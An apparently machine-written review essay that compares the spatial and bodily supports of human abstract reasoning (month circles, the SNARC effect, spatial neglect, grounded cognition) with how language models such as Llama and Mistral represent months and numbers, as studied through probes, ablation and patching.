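# Abstract Reasoning in Language Models and the Spatial and Bodily Supports of Human Thought

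## The question and how it can be tested

Abstract reasoning is thinking about things that nobody can see or touch, such as numbers, dates, logical relations and proofs. People often use space and the body to help them do it, as when they count on their fingers, sketch diagrams or talk of prices rising and falling. Here, a scaffold is a spatial, sensory or bodily process that helps someone acquire or use an abstract ability. Language models are programs that learn, mostly from text, to predict how a text continues. They have no bodies or surroundings to move through, but they also solve equations and work out dates. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists therefore disagree about whether abstract thought requires the scaffolds people use or whether these are one of several routes to it.

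To answer "What month is six months after August?", a person may picture the year as a wheel, find August and move halfway round to February. Many people do picture the year this way. Laeng and Hofseth (2019), in *Where Are the Months?*, put an empty circle on the website of Norway's public broadcaster and asked readers to place December and March on it. Of the 76,922 people who did so, 39,797 went on to a questionnaire, and 70% of these said they imagined the year as a circle. Others described lines, squares or spirals. The 70% may be somewhat high because the survey had just shown everyone a circle. People who report a picture of the year also may not use it to work out dates.

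In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the same kind of question. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less. The model also represents the months on a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle.

### Three meanings of "depends"

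"Abstract reasoning depends on a scaffold" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The acquisition claim is that a reasoner needs the scaffold to learn the ability but may drop it afterwards, as children stop counting on their fingers. The use claim is that the reasoner needs the scaffold every time it reasons abstractly. The inheritance claim is that human bodies shaped the concepts, which learners can now acquire through language without having to repeat the bodily experience.

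In its strict form, the acquisition claim predicts that a system without a body will never gain the ability, however much it reads. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that this is false of thinkers in general. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental imagery, and finds nothing that would stop it from judging that one plus one is two or proving that there are infinitely many primes. But he thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop thought, so the acquisition claim could be true of people and false of machines.

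A milder version of the claim is that the scaffold only makes learning easier. Winter and Yoshimi (2020), in *Metaphor and the Philosophical Implications of Embodied Mathematics*, call the concrete support for abstract concepts constitutive if the concepts could not exist without it, and conducive if it merely helps. They consider the evidence inconclusive between the two. For instance, children who train with a mental abacus get better at mathematics, but both versions predict this. On the milder version, a bodiless system should learn more slowly or need more examples. This is hard to check against people because models read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

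The use claim makes a sharper prediction. A system without a body should fail at the task unless it has built some internal stand-in for the scaffold, in which case damaging the stand-in should damage the reasoning. People who lose the scaffold should likewise lose the ability. The human evidence counts against the strict form of this claim. *The experiential basis of concepts* describes a review which found that patients with lesions in the motor cortex can still understand action verbs. If those patients learned the verbs before their injuries, however, this finding doesn't count against the acquisition claim.

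The inheritance claim is that a text-trained system can do well because people have already done the bodily part. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* (Reinboth and Farkaš, 2022) describes two pathways by which concepts get their meaning, a direct one through perception, action and emotion and an indirect one through language and social life. Chalmers makes a related point about reference. Someone who has only read about Barack Obama can still think about him, because the name reached the reader through a causal chain that starts with the man. The inheritance claim predicts gaps wherever language conveys little information, and Chalmers expects them for colours, bodily actions and arguably space.

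It also predicts that a model should carry traces of human spatial habits, which is hard to test. A circle of months may not be such a trace, because the months repeat in the same order whatever sort of body the writer has, and Feucht and colleagues point to research that derives these geometries from the statistics of the training data. A better test would be a feature that people add but the subject matter does not require, such as the direction in which the months run around the circle. In the Norwegian survey, 75% of respondents saw them run clockwise and 19% anticlockwise.

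### Grounded cognition and its rival

An older dispute about the form in which minds store concepts lies behind these claims. Grounded cognition is the view that thinking, including abstract thinking, reuses the systems for perception and action. Its best-known proponent, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, describes cognition in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (2020) as arising when classic cognitive processes interact with the senses, the body and the environment. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) summarises his theory of how this works, in which the mind keeps fragments of past experience and recombines them. Thinking of an apple partly reactivates the sight of red and the crunch of a bite. For an abstract concept like truth, some of the fragments come from inner experience, such as hearing that there is a cup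 on the table, looking, and noticing that the sight matches the statement.

The rival view is that concepts have an amodal format, one that belongs to no particular sense. Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) observe in *Modal and amodal cognition* that although people hear melodies and see stains, the meanings of "melody" and "stain" could still share a single format. The philosopher Edouard Machery and the cognitive neuroscientist Bradford Mahon both defend amodal concepts. Barsalou's reply to them, *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016), quotes Mahon's remark that the mind "must have something like a clutch", so that thought can run without engaging the body or the world. In Machery's version, thinking happens in the amodal system, which passes its results to the sensory and motor systems when it has to deal with the world.

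Brain scans have not settled the question, because both sides can explain the same results. When people think about the colour of a banana, regions along the brain's colour pathway become active. Barsalou takes this as evidence that thinking reuses perception. Leshinskaya and Caramazza argue that the active regions contain amodal concepts and just happen to be near the colour areas.

Few researchers now hold either extreme view. Kaup and colleagues describe a continuum with Glenberg and Gallese, who treat concepts as modal representations, at one end, Machery and Mahon at the other, and most accounts in between. Barsalou denies that concepts reduce to sensorimotor states (those of perception and bodily movement) and complains that critics keep attributing this view to him. On a hybrid account, the concept of a dog might combine a list of typical attributes with traces of experiences with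 actual dogs. Friedrich and colleagues call the hybrid view the most widely accepted one today. Reinboth and Farkaš add that abstractness comes in degrees, and that more abstract concepts rely more on the language pathway.

Researchers still dispute how much grounding there is, and for which tasks. Mathematics is the hard case. Chalmers reads the evidence there as strongly favouring the amodal view. Nathan, who is sympathetic to grounding, finds in *Grounded Mathematical Reasoning* (2014) that the body clearly contributes when learners gesture or handle objects, but writes that its role in generating and criticising proofs "seems less certain".

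Friedrich and colleagues also use language models as their example of symbols without grounding. They argue that a model's "red" consists only of its association with words such as "apple", "wine" and "sunrise". Chalmers would answer that those words are themselves linked to the world. The grounding objection is about what the model's words mean, so it could be right even if the model answered every calendar question correctly.

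### From tokens to hidden states

Testing any of this in a model requires some way of looking inside it. A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table supplies a list of numbers for each token, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, then a small network processes the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing list. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those scores.

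Training sets the 4,096 numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they encode. To do this, they can treat each hidden state as a point in a space and measure the distances and directions between points. The pattern of these distances and directions is called representational geometry.

### Present, readable, used

Researchers usually look for such a pattern by finding the few directions along which the hidden states vary most and plotting the states on them. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), ran 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is" through several models, one for each pairing of a month with a duration. The months formed a circle in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They also found circles in the older GPT-2, which could not answer the calendar questions. So a model can contain a structure without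 having the ability that the structure suggests.

A circle of this kind also doesn't show that the model has anything like a visual image. Kaup and colleagues separate two properties that people often confuse: whether a representation preserves the structure of what it represents, and whether it belongs to a particular sense, such as vision. A circle of months learned from text preserves structure but need not belong to any sense.

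Researchers use a probe to test whether a given piece of information can be recovered from a network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a probe as a simple function trained on the network's internal activations to predict something a person can interpret. Usually, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers then test it on examples it has not seen. A probe could name the month correctly even if the network's representations of the twelve months were scattered in no order, so readable information does not imply a meaningful geometry.

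Even an accurate probe can mislead, for several reasons given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can fit noise. The model's later layers may never use the information that the probe found. Researchers therefore commonly use probes to shortlist places to examine, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, and follow up with causal tests.

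*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found a wide gap between the information probes could read from a model and the information the model appeared to use. Xun studied Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. Probes read the target information almost perfectly at all six model sizes from the earliest snapshot onward. Xun then pushed the hidden states along the direction the probe had used, and compared the effect on the answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and snapshot, the push had no more effect than the random ones. Xun tried only the simplest edit, one direction at one place, so the models may still use the information in some other form.

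Xun's push is one kind of causal intervention, which means changing part of a hidden state to see whether the output changes as predicted. Adding a direction in this way is called steering. Ablation removes a direction v of length one from the hidden state h, leaving h − (h·v)v. Patching copies part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Feucht and colleagues, for example, took the part that held the starting month while the model processed "six months after October" and inserted it while the model processed "two months after April". If the model uses that part as its starting month, the answer should change from June to December. Interventions of this kind gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time at the layer where the model combines its inputs. Getting a specific answer that was predicted in advance is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost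 any damage can cause.

Evidence about people is rarely this direct. Nobody can copy the representation of October from one person's brain into another's, so psychologists rely on reaction times, scans, injuries and training studies. Much of what they find shows that people have a spatial association without showing that they use it to reason. Winter and Yoshimi raise this problem for the link between numbers and left-right space. There is little sign that the link correlates with mathematical ability, and professional mathematicians do not show it in the usual test. Some of the apparent differences between human scaffolds and model mechanisms may therefore come from the methods used to study them.

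### What a model without a body is missing

A text-only model lacks sight, touch and movement, but many current models are not text-only, and training on images can change how a model handles text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by ablation in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They calculated the difference between the average representations of text tokens and image tokens, then removed that direction while the models worked on problems without images. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, accuracy at following a route described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

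Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, the text-only model that Zhang and colleagues matched with Chameleon, lowered its score on the route task by only 2 points, so image training seems to have introduced something new in Chameleon. In the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, removing a direction taken from the image-trained version lowered scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on logical ones. Training on text alone had apparently produced part of that structure. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested only whether the models need the direction, and that their results do not show a model constructing an image-like scene.

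Their work also shows how easily an ablation can target the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing a direction estimated without real images had no effect, but removing one estimated from real images severely impaired performance on the route task. A null result may therefore mean only that the direction was poorly estimated.

Chalmers noted that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 scored much the same on standard exams. That fits with these findings, since a model can rely on different internal structure without much change in its overall score. Images also supply only some of what a body does, so a model that has seen millions of photographs of bicycles has never kept its balance on one. Researchers have to determine which support is missing for each model separately.

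Language models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, so it is no longer useful to ask whether they can reason. The open question is how they do it, and right answers alone will not reveal that. Asked which month comes six months after August, someone who moves halfway round a wheel of months and someone who adds 6 and 8 will both say February. But they will make different mistakes. The first might miscount a step, and the second might fail to turn 14 back into a month.

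## How people link numbers with space

Delays and mistakes are also the main evidence about how people hold plain numbers in mind. In 1967, the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed people pairs of digits and timed how long they took to pick the larger one. People took longer over 5 and 6 than over 5 and 9, even though both answers are obvious. The closer two numbers are, the longer people take to compare them, which is called the distance effect. The times followed much the same pattern as those for comparing the lengths of two lines, so Moyer and Landauer suggested that people turn digits into mental quantities and compare those.

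The size effect is that people find 8 and 9 harder to compare than 2 and 3, although both pairs differ by one. The related ratio effect is that difficulty depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so telling 16 dots from 32 is about as hard as telling 8 from 16. It is clearest when people judge which of two groups has more dots without time to count. The ratio effect resembles Weber's law, which the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber worked out for sensations such as weight. Under this law, the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of what they start with. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200.

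A logarithmic mental scale would explain all of this. On such a scale, the gap between two numbers is the logarithm of their ratio, so equal ratios are equally far apart. The gap between 20 and 30 is ln(30/20), or 0.41, while the gap between 80 and 90 is only 0.12. Suppose the mental value of each number varies independently from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between two such values then has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21. Someone who always picks the larger value will be right about 97% of the time with 20 and 30 dots, and about 71% of the time with 80 and 90.

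An evenly spaced inner scale also predicts scores of 97% and 71% if its wobble grows with the number, with a standard deviation of 15% of the number. Response patterns therefore show that people tell quantities apart by ratio, but these patterns are little help in distinguishing a compressed scale from one that gets blurrier as numbers grow. Researchers often call both kinds of scale compressed, and they have found similar codes for number size inside language models.

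### The parity experiment

The classic evidence that people link numbers with a direction in space comes from an experiment that Stanislas Dehaene, Serge Bossini and Pascal Giraux published in 1993. They found that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, and named this the Spatial-Numerical Association of Response Codes (SNARC) effect. They explained it with the mental number line, the hypothesis that people represent numbers as ordered positions along a line in the mind.

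*One and only SNARC?* (Roth, Caffier and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of this work online with native English speakers. In each trial, a small square appears in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then a digit replaces it. The participant decides as fast as possible whether the digit is odd or even, pressing one key with the left index finger for even and another with the right for odd. In other blocks the keys are swapped, so each hand eventually responds to every digit. The digit's numerical size is irrelevant to the task.

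For each digit, the researchers subtract the average left-hand response time from the average right-hand response time, then fit a straight line to these differences against the size of the digit. A negative slope means that the right hand gets faster relative to the left as the numbers grow. When Roth and colleagues used the digits 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average slope was −10.2 milliseconds per unit. On the fitted line, the left hand is about 20 milliseconds faster for 1 and the right hand is about 21 milliseconds faster for 5, in a task where a response takes about half a second.

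Dehaene and colleagues had also found that the effect depends on the other numbers in the set. When the set ran from 0 to 5, people answered 4 and 5 faster with the right hand, and when it ran from 4 to 9, they answered the same digits faster with the left. Researchers often cite this as proof that only relative size matters, but the result came from 12 people, and a 1996 replication had 24. Roth and colleagues recruited 200 people for the same two sets and analysed data from 173. People again answered 4 faster with the right hand in the lower set, by 16 milliseconds, and faster with the left hand in the higher set, by 12 milliseconds. The slopes in the two sets were almost identical, at −5.5 and −5.8.

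That result seemed to clearly support relative size, but the design had two flaws. One set included zero, which people process unusually and are often unsure is even, and in both sets the odd numbers were larger on average than the even ones. Roth and colleagues fixed these flaws in a second experiment, which compared the set 1, 2, 4 and 5 with the set 4, 5, 7 and 8. They recruited 300 people and analysed data from 255. Relative size still mattered, but the slope was now −10.2 in the lower set and −5.9 in the higher one. The left hand's speed advantage on the smallest number was also about twice as large when that number was 1 as when it was 4. Roth and colleagues conclude that the mapping is partly flexible and partly fixed, and suggest that the fixed part may arise because people use small numbers more often.

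### Where the direction comes from

A stored number line can explain some of these results if people can zoom in on the part they need. It has more trouble explaining experiments in which the order of the items is unrelated to their size. Abrahamse, van Dijck and Fias (2016), in *How Does Working Memory Enable Number-Induced Spatial Biases?*, describe studies in which people memorised a series such as 3-1-8-6-4 and then responded only to digits that belonged to it. People associated digits from early in the series with the left and later ones with the right, whatever their size. The same happened with letters and pictures. The ordinary SNARC effect also disappears when people have to keep enough other material in mind.

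Abrahamse and colleagues therefore argue that people store the order of the numbers 1 to 9 but no positions in space. When a task calls for numbers, they argue, people temporarily arrange them in working memory, which holds what they are currently using. The arrangement runs from left to right because people read and write that way. They suggest that a very well-learned list could also produce the distance effect, which would weaken the case that digits evoke an inner quantity. On their account, the familiar list can be active alongside the set used in an experiment, which could explain why 1 lies further left than 4 in Roth's data. Their account doesn't obviously explain why the slope is steeper among small numbers.

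Another account explains the link through words, without requiring a mental number line. *The Impact of Mathematical Proficiency on the Number-Space Association* (Hoffmann, Mussolin and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which people pair the concept "small" with "left" and "large" with "right", and the pairing affects them only when they choose a response.

Reading direction probably plays some part. *How you map numbers in your mind isn't universal* (Lazareva and Gazes, 2026) reports that the left-to-right pattern often reverses among readers of right-to-left languages such as Arabic, and that Farsi speakers who move from Iran to France gradually shift towards it. Abrahamse and colleagues cite a study in which Hebrew-English bilinguals ordered English letters from left to right and Hebrew letters from right to left, which a single stored line would not produce. But newer evidence is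 more mixed, and *Culture shapes the SNARC-like effect for visual speed* (2026) cites recent research that found a weakened effect in Iranian participants. People who never learned to read or count show no effect on average, either because they don't map numbers to space or because they map them in different directions that cancel out.

The Science News article *Everyone maps numbers in space* reports that Indigenous Bolivians who were asked to arrange bananas by ripeness put them in order, but rarely in the same direction. This gives some support to the idea that people's different directions cancel out across a group, but the evidence is indirect because the bananas stood for the passage of time rather than for numbers.

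Others trace the direction of the mental number line to the brain. *The origin of the mental number line may be biological, not cultural* (Petrova, 2025) reports an experiment on chicks, whose brain halves specialise when light reaches the eggs in the last days of incubation. The chicks with this specialisation ordered numbers from left to right. One of the researchers, Rosa Rugani, told Neuroscience News that the specialisation is "necessary" for the number line.

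A follow-up in the same study suggests that this conclusion is too strong. The chicks had learned to find food at the fourth cap in a row. When the researchers varied the spacing, so that only the cap's place in the count was a reliable guide, neither group of chicks preferred a side. The specialisation may therefore make chicks scan a row from the left without making them think of small numbers as being on the left. The researchers think this way of scanning could help with foraging. In other species, the direction can vary between individuals. Lazareva and Gazes found that some orangutans and gorillas ordered quantities from left to right and others from right to left. Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University reports on its website that pigeons and jays also have strong, stable preferences that differ from bird to bird.

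### Whether numbers move attention

If people place numbers on a mental line, merely seeing a digit might draw their attention to one side. Martin Fischer and colleagues reported this effect in 2003. They showed people a digit in the middle of a screen, then a target on the left or right, and asked them to press a key when they saw the target. People detected targets on the left faster after small digits and targets on the right faster after large ones, even though the digits did not predict the side. Supporters of the mental number line took this as some of its best evidence because people pressed the same key for both sides, so choosing a hand could not explain the result.

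The finding did not replicate in a 2020 study by Lincoln Colling and colleagues, which tested 1,105 participants across 17 laboratories. *Perceiving numerosity does not cause automatic shifts of spatial attention* (Pellegrino, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) summarises this result and reports an experiment with 28 students that used clouds of dots instead of digits. After small clouds, the average response took 324 milliseconds for targets on the left and 325 for targets on the right. After large clouds, it took 329 milliseconds on both sides.

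*Does Number Perception Cause Automatic Shifts of Spatial Attention?* (He, He and colleagues, 2020) did find the effect in 30 Chinese students, with Arabic digits and with two kinds of Chinese numeral. The effect's strength varied with the delay before the target, and it was clearest at half a second. But the sample was small and the statistical evidence was modest, so the study counts for much less than the results from the 17 laboratories. People can also produce such shifts on purpose. Imagining numbers on a clock face moves attention to where they sit on the clock, and the usual effect reverses when people imagine a number line that runs the other way. So people can use a spatial layout if they set one up, but a digit doesn't seem to evoke one automatically.

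### How much individuals differ

Most of this research reports group averages, but Lazareva and Gazes also looked at individual participants. They asked native English speakers in the United States to judge digits, numbers of dots and the brightness of a square. The averages for numbers ran from left to right as usual, but nearly a quarter of participants showed the opposite pattern for dots. For brightness, participants split almost evenly between the two directions. In *Bucknell Professor's Research Challenges Long-held Beliefs About How We Think About Numbers* (Ferlazzo, 2026), Gazes said that a stable mental number line should have produced a consistent direction in such a group, and that the same person often changed direction between tasks.

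Some of this variety must be noise. In the lower set of Roth's second experiment, individual slopes had an average of −10.2 and a standard deviation of 14.3. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 24% will be above zero, and many of those could belong to people with a weak left-to-right association and a few slow trials. Researchers would also see an even split for brightness if people had no association at all. Testing the same people repeatedly on one task would show whether a right-to-left pattern is a lasting trait.

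The effect also depends on the task. In *Do Language Cues Shape Spatial–Numerical Associations?*, Chinese-English bilinguals who read number words showed the effect when they judged the numbers' size (60 people), but not reliably when they judged whether the numbers were odd or even (52 people). If people consulted a fixed number line whenever they met a number, the effect should have appeared in both tasks.

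### Whether the link matters for mathematics

Hoffmann and colleagues tested 95 university students and found that the link between numbers and space was weakest among students of number-heavy subjects and strongest among those who reported difficulties with numbers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who are good at mathematics depended on a mental number line to calculate. Cipora, Hohol and colleagues (2015), in *Professional mathematicians differ from controls in their spatial-numerical associations*, compared doctoral students in mathematics, in fields that apply it, and in the humanities and social sciences. The mathematicians showed no statistically reliable link. He, Nuerk and colleagues (2020), in *A gifted SNARC?*, tested children at a Beijing school that selects for high ability and found that the link did not differ reliably between gifted pupils and those in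 ordinary classes.

| Study | Group | People | Average slope (ms per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Number-heavy subjects | 38 | −5.3 |
| | Other subjects | 38 | −8.8 |
| | Difficulties with numbers | 19 | −13.2 |
| Cipora and colleagues | Mathematicians | 14 | −1.7 |
| | Engineers and similar | 15 | −4.8 |
| | Humanities and social sciences | 15 | −8.5 |
| He, Nuerk and colleagues | Gifted children | 74 | −5.2 |
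| | Other children | 91 | −9.8 |

The adult results are weaker than they appear in the table. Nine of the 14 mathematicians still had a negative slope, and the mathematicians' average did not differ reliably from the engineers'. The mathematicians also scored higher on a reasoning test, and the difference between groups was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for this, though Cipora and colleagues consider that analysis inconclusive. In Hoffmann's study, 17 of the 19 students with difficulties were women, compared with about half in the other groups. He, Nuerk and colleagues count eleven adult studies in the literature. Eight found no relation between mathematical skill and the effect, and three found a weaker effect in people with more skill.

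Four of seven earlier studies of children found the opposite pattern, with a stronger effect in those who were better at mathematics. The Beijing results are inconclusive because each child answered only four times per digit with each hand, and the individual slopes were very unreliable. This is less of a problem for group averages, but the gifted children's slope was about half that of the others, and the data were only mild evidence that the groups did not differ.

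A weaker effect could also mean several things. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that skilled people retrieve a digit's parity so quickly that its size has less time to interfere. The test would then measure how well people ignore irrelevant information, and a small slope would be a sign of efficient processing. Cipora and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may think of numbers more abstractly, or may map them to space in so many ways that no single direction dominates. If their mapping is this flexible, mathematicians could use space constantly and still show no SNARC effect. The results do make it unlikely that mathematical skill builds on a fixed left-to-right habit.

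Other links between number and space also look weak. *Open hands, large numbers* (2025) found that people who made outward gestures while naming random numbers chose slightly larger ones than people who made inward gestures. The paper concluded that these results suggest limits to how useful such associations are.

### Spatial neglect

Brain injury is the closest human counterpart to a causal intervention. After damage to the right side of the brain, some patients develop spatial neglect, in which they fail to notice things on their left. When asked to mark the middle of a line, they mark a point too far to the right. In 2002, Marco Zorzi and colleagues found that patients with neglect make a similar error with numbers alone. When asked for the number halfway between 1 and 9, they typically chose 7. This similarity suggests that people use their sense of space to find the middle of a range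 of numbers.

In a later paper, *Spatial displacement of numbers on a vertical number line in spatial neglect*, Mihulowicz, Klein and colleagues (2015) review evidence that some patients misjudge the middle of lines but not of number ranges, while others do the opposite. Some patients who misjudged number ranges had a normal SNARC effect. A statistical analysis found three separate factors behind performance on the usual tests, which were spatial attention, memory for visual layouts and memory for words. A patient might therefore give the wrong midpoint for the range 1 to 9 because of trouble holding the range in mind, rather than a problem with a mental number line.

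Mihulowicz and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 35 patients, all within two weeks of a right-sided stroke, to mark 13 two-digit numbers on a vertical line with 0 at the bottom and 100 at the top. Because the line was vertical, neglect of the left side should not have affected the answers. The 29 patients without neglect spaced the numbers almost evenly. The six with neglect placed numbers just below the middle too high, and for four of them a logarithmic curve fitted the marks best.

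This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and only the difference at 48 remained significant after correction for testing many numbers. The patients with neglect also had lesions about three times as large on average, so their errors may reflect the amount of brain damage rather than the loss of spatial attention. Someone who misplaces 48 on a line may also still be able to add 48 and 37.

It is well established that people treat numbers as ordered quantities, and that how easily they tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. People who read from left to right also commonly link smaller numbers with the left and larger ones with the right, but nobody has shown that calculation needs this link. Lacking a sense of left and right therefore does not deprive a language model of anything people are known to need for arithmetic.

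## How language models represent the size of numbers

People take longer to compare two numbers that are close together. A language model spends the same time on every token, regardless of the question's difficulty, so researchers who look for this pattern in models need a substitute for reaction time. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, used the similarity between the vectors a model first assigns to two numbers. They assumed that the more similar the vectors, the longer a person would take to tell the numbers apart. On that assumption, models of several designs showed the distance, size and ratio effects. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, used confidence, meaning the share of probability that a model puts on the right answer. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was more confident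 when comparing numbers that were further apart or animals that differed more in size. With months the effect reversed, and GPT-3 was most confident about months that were next to each other.

A distance effect is weak evidence about how the numbers are spaced, because any ordered line would produce one. The starting lists may not be in order. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Golkar and colleagues, who plotted the starting lists for successive integers along their main directions of variation and found no orderly sequence. Most later research therefore examines the model's hidden states after it has processed the number in context.

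### Four descriptions of the same numbers

Three pairs of numbers show how much the possible arrangements differ.

| Pair | Gap on an evenly spaced line | Gap on a logarithmic line | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

On an evenly spaced line, 10 and 20 are ten times as far apart as 1 and 2. On a logarithmic line the two gaps are equal, because the second number in each pair is twice the first, and the gap between 100 and 101 is about one-seventieth as large. If a model stores numbers as strings of digits, all three pairs are equally far apart, because in each pair a single digit changes by one.

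AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found something close to a logarithmic number line. They gave six models short prompts that required them to copy a number, using the numbers 1 to 20 and others near 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and measured how the gaps between the groups of numbers grew along it. If each gap is β times the one before, a linear scale gives β = 10 and a logarithmic one gives β = 1. β was 1.05 for Mistral 7B, 0.83 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B. The highest of the six values was 1.33, far closer to 1 than to 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the numbers were barely in order along this direction, so its value of 1.14 means little.

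The chosen direction accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variation in the hidden states, so they could also contain other codes. AlQuabeh and colleagues also ran the experiment with random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings lined up nearly as well as the numbers and were at least as compressed. Larger numbers are longer strings, so part of the apparent number line may reflect the length of the string rather than the size of the number.

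*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) trained linear probes to read numbers from hidden states and concluded that the encoding is linear. But a probe trained to output the value is fitted to make its outputs match, so it can straighten a curved representation. When AlQuabeh and colleagues switched to a method of this kind, β rose from 0.83 to 2.62 in LLaMA-2-7B, and to nearly 15 in Mistral. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve is also almost straight. For example, the natural logarithm rises by 0.0100 from 100 to 101 and by 0.0091 from 109 to 110.

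The probes of Zhu, Dai and Sui tracked the true values closely but were seldom exact, which is a puzzle if models use this code for exact arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that a model asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva also had the model compare pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. On any number line, a difference in the hundreds should be much easier to detect than one in the units, but Llama got 94% right when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

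They then trained probes to place each digit on its own circle. A digit t goes to the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. On numbers held back from training, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time. The similarity between the two models is striking because Llama treats each number up to 999 as one token, while Mistral splits numbers into digits.

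To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva turned one digit halfway round its circle at layer 3, which should change 375 into 325, and asked the model to add zero. The model gave exactly the predicted number 10% to 15% of the time, and a number close to it about half the time. A comparable edit based on a linear code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some causal role, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also use other codes. They suggest that representing numbers as digits makes them less sensitive to noise, because an error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a number line but is too small to change any one digit.

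In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, explained 21% alone. Together, the two measures explained 73% on average. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers or as text changed the relative influence of the two measures but never eliminated either.

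Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether shared digits could lead models to a bad decision. A prompt asked for a compound at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685 and 791. The 685 tube shares more digits with the target, but 791 is much closer in value. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones, while GPT-4o did so in only 0.02% and 0.41%. Llama-3.1-70B chose the wrong tube in 11% of three-digit problems, yet edit distance had explained only 11% of its similarity ratings, against 36% of GPT-4o's. A model's similarity ratings therefore poorly predict its mistakes when the question is clear.

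These findings can all be true because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, enough for a compressed scale in some directions and digit circles in others. Principal component analysis picks up the largest source of variation, probes pick up what they are trained to predict, and similarity ratings combine whatever information the model uses to answer. People, like models, show signs of processing numbers by their digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reviews experiments in which people's reaction times to two-digit numbers jumped at the boundaries between decades, and others in which people processed tens and units separately.

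### From spacing to behaviour

A compressed scale matters for reasoning only if the model consults it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined both the spacing and its use, and registered the main predictions before collecting any data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five simple sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number, and measured the distance d between all 325 pairs. Three formulas competed to predict these distances, with the constants a and b fitted at each layer:

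- evenly spaced: d = a + b × |n₁ − n₂|
- logarithmic: d = a + b × |log n₁ − log n₂|
- power law: d = a + b × |n₁^β − n₂^β|

The power law gives even spacing when β is 1 and approaches logarithmic spacing as β falls towards zero. For both models, the best value of β for numbers was about 0.01. At that value, the gap from 10 to 20 is only 2% larger than the gap from 1 to 2.

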